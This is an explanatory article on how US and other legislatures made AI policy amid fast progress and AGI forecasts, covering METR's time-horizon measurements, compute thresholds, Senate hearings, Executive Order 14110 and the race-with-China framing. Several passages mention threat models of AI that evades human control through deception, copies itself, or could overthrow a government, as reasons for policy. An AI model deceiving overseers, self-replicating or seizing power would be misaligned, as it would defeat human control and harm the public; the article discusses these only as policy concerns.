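# Democratic law-making under fast AI progress and expectations of AGI

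## What AGI expectations are and why law lags behind technology

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Whether any existing system qualifies is disputed, but the expectation of AGI has influenced politics for several years. Since 2023, legislatures and governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain have made AI policy while the technology improved within months and many of its developers predicted human-level or superhuman systems soon. Some politicians concluded that rules had to come early, while others concluded that rules would make their country lose an AI race it had to win.

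Both camps were acting on a forecast, through procedures that often take years. This problem is older than AI, and scholars of law, technology and politics had terms for it well before ChatGPT.

### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

Superintelligence is the stronger term, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual task. (It is unrelated to "Super Intelligence", which the US executive branch adopted in September 2026 as its official name for AI of any kind.) A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one today.

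AGI is the hardest of these to define. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) records two very different definitions. The usual one is that AGI can perform any intellectual function that a human can. The other is a financial benchmark. According to press reports, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft count AGI as achieved when it has generated at least $100 billion in profits.

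Suppose a legislature required a permit before anyone released "AGI". Under the first definition, a company could avoid the requirement by showing one intellectual task that its model fails, and an inspector could never finish testing every task. Under the second, nobody would know whether a product needed a permit until it had been on sale for years. The law could also cover a mediocre product with a huge market but not a model far beyond human ability that a laboratory used only internally and earned nothing from directly. Changing the first definition to "most" intellectual work helps, but a court would then have to decide which work counts and whose performance sets the standard.

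Experts would not settle the matter for the court either. Belsunces Gonçalves cites some researchers who hold that language models are already AGI and others who hold that current methods can never produce it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence soon, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

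### What forecasters expected in late 2026

People have long predicted AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves lists several predictions: in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and in September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence. By November 2026 some forecasters were talking about months.

Patel was among those who shortened their forecasts. Earlier in the year, he had guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Part of the reason was mathematics, where AI had gone in about three years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem,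 one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems under human control, was more alarmed than Erdil about the near term. According to Patel's account in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thought that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

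These figures refer to different events, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 is partly due to different definitions. The gap also matters less for policy than it seems to. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a serious plan was needed even at the lower probability.

They disagree mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. The loop speeds up only if every step holds, and the second is doubtful because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which extra labour does not supply. Davidson judged that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting that limit. That rules out the strongest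 version of the objection, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore moved a long way towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion in AI progress afterwards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted that shift. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given it inside access. In Patel's summary, METR found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and credited most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation even for those who saw it, and legislators,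 who cannot see it, have no way to check METR's conclusion.

### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes the chart that many of these forecasts rely on. It tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time.

The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

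p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the model's chance of success, and β the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It expresses difficulty and not running time; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

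By the newest estimate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes this figure from the news site The Information, which was reporting on METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached tasks that take a person about a working week. At that doubling rate, task length grows about tenfold during the year a bill might take to pass.

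The estimated pace of growth in time horizons depends somewhat on the tasks used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, with no change in the models. Still, the doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

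The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, because too few of the test tasks are hard enough for them to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before the November update, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March considered that guess much too low.

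Equal steps on the chart can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

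A bigger worry is that the tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can mark, unlike most jobs. In the November update METR added work that needs judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison uses an extrapolation through a separate index of benchmark scores, not METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. But a gap that large is hard to explain by the conversion alone, and "a week of human work" on the chart does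 not mean a week of an employee's job.

### Compute thresholds

A time horizon would make a poor legal trigger. It can't be measured until the model exists, METR needs at least a week or two to measure it, and some models are never measured. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power instead.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's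 AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

A threshold based on training compute is practical because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether the duties apply. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms. But compute is a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes over time. Better methods produce the same capability with less compute. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, and neither adds much to the training total. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push more and more models over the threshold, including unremarkable ones. Any fixed threshold therefore depends on a forecast about technology, and legislators who adopt one need a way to change it.

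### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

That ageing is a small instance of what the legal scholar Gary Marchant called the pacing problem, the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes technology as often advancing exponentially while institutions adapt at a linear pace. Drawing on the policy analyst Adam Thierer, it gives three causes: technology accelerates, the public takes up new products ever more eagerly, and political systems gradually lose their ability to adapt. Marci Harris, who co-wrote the essay, adds that Congress trails both the industries it regulates and the executive branch, and that its own offices are late to adopt modern tools. The lag behind the executive branch matters a good deal for AI, because a president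 can sign an order while Congress is still holding hearings.

The gap between law and technology does not always widen, because old law often covers new technology without amendment. For example, fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Some of the slowness is also deliberate. Committee stages, second chambers, public consultation and judicial review take time because they give opponents a chance to find mistakes. Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, within about six weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and critics have complained ever since that few members had time to read it.

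Even a fast legislature would face the problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it and changing course is hard. Collingridge's example was the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unsealed roads. Faster law-making would not have corrected that error, because the commissioners did not know what harm cars would do.

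Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs of error. Expectations of AGI make that advice harder to follow. If Kokotajlo is right, the interval between "too early to know" and "too late to change" could be a year or so, and some mistakes would be irreversible. If Erdil's forecast of 2040 is closer, a legislature that locks in strict rules now may be regulating systems that will be obsolete by the time AGI arrives.

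### How a forecast reaches the agenda

Most issues never get a legislature's attention. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US government, describes three separate streams. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, crises or complaints. The second is proposals, which specialists redraft for years whether or not anyone is asking for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and changes of leadership. Occasionally the streams meet and a "policy window" opens, and advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs push their ready-made proposal through it. Windows close quickly, so an existing draft has a large advantage over a better one that would take six months to write.

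On this account, law stays the same for a while and then changes suddenly, rather than following technology at a steady rate. Forecasts of AGI belong to the first stream, where they are unusual because they can make a problem vivid before any disaster has happened. METR's chart draws attention to AI progress roughly as a rising unemployment figure draws attention to the economy.

Advocates can also try to force open a policy window. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) calls one method securitisation. A speaker with some standing, such as a minister, a general or the head of a company, declares that something precious, perhaps the nation, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker addresses an audience whose consent counts, usually a parliament or the public, and demands something that ordinary politics would refuse, such as secrecy, emergency money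 or a power without the usual review. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the issue then leaves normal debate.

Warnings about AI have been used to argue for opposite policies. Belsunces Gonçalves points to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and others who compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race with China. They present the nation as in danger and the remedy as investment on an exceptional scale, unobstructed by regulation. Christiano's warning also pairs a threat with a remedy, but the threat is to humanity from the technology itself, and the remedy, as Mowshowitz relays it, is a pause in work on better frontier algorithms. The theory concerns whether the audience had the information and time to refuse the remedy, not whether either threat is real.

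### Deep hype, and the reply to it

Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and treats the uncertainty around AGI as a source of power for those who promote it. Ordinary hype is attached to a product, builds for a short while and ends in disappointment if the product fails. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise now and disappointment can be postponed indefinitely. Vagueness about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money keeps investors hopeful, while vagueness about its consequences, from unemployment to extinction, keeps governments listening. Promoters can call for urgent action because AGI seems near, yet it stays distant enough that they don't have to answer for the dates they predict. They also present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the rightful guardians of the future. The main example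 is Altman, who heads a company building AGI and also founded Worldcoin, an identity and payments scheme for the world that AGI would create.

The description fits some of the record well, since a date like "a few thousand days" can slip for years without anyone being wrong. But the argument rests on a reading of public statements by AGI's promoters and does not trace a particular law to them. It is also hard to disprove, because promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both count as evidence of hype. And many of the forecasts of late 2026 can be checked. Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil predicted that by then AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store. Cotra named a number and a date, and within two months wrote that the number already looked much too low.

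A simpler reply is that a forecast can serve an interest and still be right. A drug company profits from the claim that its drug works, which is a good reason to demand a trial but does not predict the trial's result. Naam likewise calls the forecasters honest and disputes their numbers. That was possible because OpenAI had published detailed figures on its internal use of AI and Google had started to do the same. Anthropic had not released data of that quality, although its progress had just persuaded several forecasters to bring their dates forward.

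## Washington's first response, 2023 to 2025: hearings and an executive order that was revoked

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

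On 30 May a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. In a poll that July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same wording, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

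The companies ignored the pause letter's proposal. The extinction statement warned of a threat without proposing a measure, so executives could sign it without promising anything, and politicians could cite it in support of almost any measure.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held its first hearing in a series on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The subcommittee held five more hearings by September 2024, on principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of AI company insiders.

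Leach (2026) analyzed all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, using 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of testimony into themes, looking for ideas about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. She found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving American values.

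Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names. She lists eight purely as industry, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another five had past or partial industry ties, including Bengio and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. Industry was therefore the largest group, but some of the people with industry ties came to criticise the companies. More strikingly, nobody on the list represented a trade union or a civil rights organisation.

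The theme of inevitability affected policy most directly. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", said William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Altman said his company could either release the technology gradually so that society could adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it. At the second hearing, in July 2023, Blumenthal dismissed the proposed pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for one. Blumenthal also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, which can be a reason to slow a technology down, but he treated the speed of the race as proof that nobody could slow it.

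Leach argues that this belief made the senators' job easier, since problems that seem unavoidable need no legislation. She also points out the contradiction in industry witnesses describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it.

Caveats also disappeared over time. In May Altman said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

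The study is weaker on where senators got these ideas. Leach gives representative quotations without counting how often each theme came up. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The hearings excluded a pause from serious discussion, but the belief in inevitability did not rule out all regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models. It never became law, but it went well beyond the rules for specific uses that IBM's witness had recommended.

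### Schumer's forums and the $32 billion roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought AI fell under too many committees for the usual process to be enough. With the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, he organised briefings for senators and then nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. More than 150 experts attended the forums, which were closed to the public and press. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman came to the first, along with the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, and leaders of civil rights groups. More than 70 senators attended at least one forum. Some, including Elizabeth Warren, asked whether the format was open enough, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security.

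The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's testimony. Its most concrete recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target taken from an earlier national commission on AI. The senators also wanted emergency appropriations to cover the shortfall until spending reached that level. Some press accounts spread the $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap gives it as an annual figure.

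The working group's senators mostly left questions of regulation to committees. They encouraged committees to "consider" rules tied to what AI systems can do, and to work out when the government should require tests before release. They acknowledged that experts do not agree on what AGI is or how to tell when it has arrived, and asked committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and the size of the risk, and then develop a policy. This was a sensible research agenda, but the working group had no bill to advance while, in John Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open.

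In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer defended the process by arguing that "The longer we wait, the bigger the gap becomes." He hoped Congress would pass legislation by the end of the year. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) report in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* that he had already ruled out waiting for a single comprehensive law and had left each committee to move when it was ready. On the day of the roadmap's release, the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections, none of which became law before the session ended.

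*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap. IBM's chief executive praised it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into closed meetings. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights in the Biden White House, objected that a year of private meetings had produced a document that did not hold companies accountable. There is no good evidence that Schumer meant to stall, and the forums taught a large part of the Senate something about AI. But they also used up most of the time available, and committees received the roadmap less than six months before a presidential election.

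Two years later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that there had been little follow-up and that Congress was still refraining from imposing rules. A narrow exception was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had suggested legislation on that subject in a single sentence.

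### How Executive Order 14110 worked

President Biden acted faster than Congress. On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, he signed an executive order that gave federal agencies dozens of tasks on subjects from hiring discrimination to biological weapons. Most of the order directed the government's own staff, and section 4.2 was the part that bound private companies.

A president needs a basis in an existing statute to impose a duty on companies. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from industry. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large general-purpose models that could seriously help non-experts make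 weapons of mass destruction, could enable powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order relied on thresholds of computing power:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute for a model in general;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a threshold a thousand times lower;
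- for data centres, a cluster of connected machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The government would learn about both the models above the threshold and the machines that could train them. No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order. Commerce also had to revise the thresholds regularly, and could do so without asking Congress.

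Section 4.2 required companies above a threshold to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how they protected both from theft, and the results of "red-team" safety tests, in which staff attack a system to find its flaws. The section did not let the government block a release, so a company could report an alarming result and still launch the product.

The deadlines were short by federal standards. Commerce had 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days, until late July, to write guidelines for testing. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report any tests they had done for specified dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons or copy itself. Commerce started demanding information in January, but did not propose a permanent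 regulation, which would require quarterly reports, until September 2024, and had not finished it when Biden left office.

A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority under the Act. It argued that Congress wrote the Act for production and supply crises involving tangible goods, and that earlier presidents had used it that way, so it could not support general regulation of AI. In Biden's favour, he used the Act to collect information, which is a much smaller step than telling a company what to do with its models. But a standing duty to report safety tests goes further than a survey of factory capacity. No court settled the question before it became moot.

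### What survived the revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He did so in an order that cancelled many of Biden's actions. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI.

The reporting duty disappeared, but other parts of the order lasted, mostly because others had a use for them. NIST's published guidance remained available to any company that wanted it. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up after the order, stayed open, and in June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). California's legislature put the figure of 10^26 operations into a state law that year. In 2026 Trump signed his own order, which included some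 similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but kept federal oversight of advanced models voluntary.

Biden could act faster by executive order than by statute, and he probably could not have got a comparable bill through the Republican-controlled House of Representatives. But the order would last only if his successor kept it, so companies had less reason to organise themselves around a duty that might end after the next election. Trump would have needed votes in both chambers to repeal a statute, although a hostile administration can also leave a statute unenforced. After signing the order, Biden himself asked Congress to legislate.

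### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

One objection to the warnings of 2023 was that they drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The day after the extinction statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that other risks were as important and far more urgent, particularly people misusing AI. In Scientific American, the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further, citing Altman's Senate testimony and accusing AI companies of using pseudoscientific research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a milder objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They took long-term risks seriously but thought that extreme positions about superintelligence weakened AI governance.

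The claim is partly about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, another read the same number about immediate harms, and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

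The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18, though they should have fallen if the objection were right about individuals. Only one result favoured the objection. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

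This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) adds to it. The paper tested political messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction mobilised them least, while jobs and children mobilised them most. A warning that moves so few people is unlikely to distract them much from other concerns.

Legislators, however, have to choose among risks because committees have limited hearing days and staff, whereas a survey respondent can rate every risk as serious. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a single reading, while a senator may hear the same warning from company executives for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Research on officials is scarce. *Local US officials' views on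 the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of what US policymakers think about AI.

The closest experiment on lawmakers took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI policy. They varied the message at random and recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar, as they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Compared with a plain message about the sender, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Messages about social and ethical issues, including a story about a man whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, worked as well as messages about the economy and competition with China. Stories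 can evidently win a legislator's attention, but none of the emails was about extinction, and the experiment did not measure what legislators neglected in order to read the material.

Washington's actions in these years fit the objection poorly. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy as well as catastrophic risk. Schumer's forums included sessions on jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and only one session was devoted to safeguarding against AI risks. The roadmap did give little attention to civil rights, and the law professor Spencer Overton found the word "bias" in it three times, twice in the appendix. But the critics whom Miller and Hendrix quoted mostly blamed the emphasis on innovation, defence spending and the interests of large technology companies, not warnings about extinction.

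## The race to AGI in US defence and export policy

Schumer's working group had asked committees to find out what AGI was before they made policy about it. Others in Washington were already arguing that the United States must build AGI before China does, because it is only a few years away and will decide the balance of power. This argument went from a self-published essay to a federal statute in eighteen months, though the statute is much more modest.

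### From an essay to a "Manhattan Project-like" programme

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that developers had been roughly tripling training compute each year and that better algorithms had contributed about as much again. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as letting a chatbot use tools. If these trends continued for four more years, he expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school pupil.

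Aschenbrenner's political conclusion depends on several further claims. He argued that AGI systems would take over AI research, compress a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence, which would allow whoever had it to overwhelm any rival's armed forces. China might obtain superintelligence by stealing an American model, because the laboratories guarded their work badly. He expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028 with a national effort called "The Project". He also argued that racing could improve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make its systems safe, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others were right. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the forecast, since he had founded an investment firm to bet on AGI.

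On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body of twelve members appointed by congressional leaders, proposed a similar idea to Congress. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for supplies. The Commission named no budget. It also defined AGI in two incompatible ways in one sentence, as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is closer to superintelligence, and a programme could meet the first years before the second.

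The report offered little evidence for such a large proposal. The commissioners documented China's state support for AI in general, along with quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. They did not show that Beijing had a programme to reach AGI first, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out soon afterwards. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, nevertheless said that China was racing towards AGI. There was better evidence that Chinese companies were pursuing it. The founder of the AI laboratory DeepSeek had said openly that AGI was his goal, and DeepSeek's models surprised many Americans two months after the report. But the Commission wanted to match a government crash programme, and a company's ambition did not show that one existed.

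### The House China committee, 25 June 2025

Seven months later, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on the idea under the title "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records testimony from three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official then at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

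The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by declaring a new Cold War with AI at its centre. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from "The Matrix" to explain AGI and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Clark thought the comparison with the Manhattan Project was partly wrong, since private companies had built the most advanced AI, but he agreed that the energy and computing power had to be in the United States. He said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027.

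Nearly everyone in the room accepted that there was a race, and many used it to argue for something they already wanted. Moolenaar had a bill to make chipmakers verify where their chips were. Torres wanted to save tax credits for clean energy, and cited figures showing that China added eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii objected to budget cuts at NIST, Shontel Brown of Ohio wanted apprenticeships, and Krishnamoorthi opposed deporting the immigrants on whom AI research depends. Clark asked for tighter chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and for more government testing and use of AI. In Kingdon's terms, the race was a problem to which specialists and politicians could attach almost any proposal they had ready.

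Beall argued that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage. The second, towards superintelligence, was a race against time, because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He recommended deregulation and faster deployment for the first race. For the second, he recommended a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. When Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked for a red line, Beall named the point at which AI could build its own successors.

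The remedies did not fit the timetable well. Clark stressed to the committee that there was very little time to act. But when Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory outside checks, Clark answered that "it is too early", because government and industry first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. There is some sense in this, since a law cannot require a test that does not exist. By Clark's own dates, though, the tests would be ready about six months before the technology, and Congress would only then start on a law requiring their use.

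Mahnken was the least willing to make predictions. He feared that American worries about AI would slow the country down, and suspected that China was having no similar conversation about risk. That suspicion was poorly founded, since China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023 and its regulators already required security assessments for many public chatbots. Mahnken also worried that Chinese commanders might come to believe that AI could find them the perfect plan for taking Taiwan, and start a war because of that belief. Zach Nunn of Iowa replied that Americans also needed to be realistic about what they expected from AI.

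### How many members believe it?

A China committee attracts members who worry about China, so one of its hearings cannot show what Congress as a whole thinks. An enthusiast later spent a few hundred dollars trying to find out with AI. Anthropic's Claude searched the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the results on three scales: how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

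Roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4%, seemed to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter. Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats. Members of both parties brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China.

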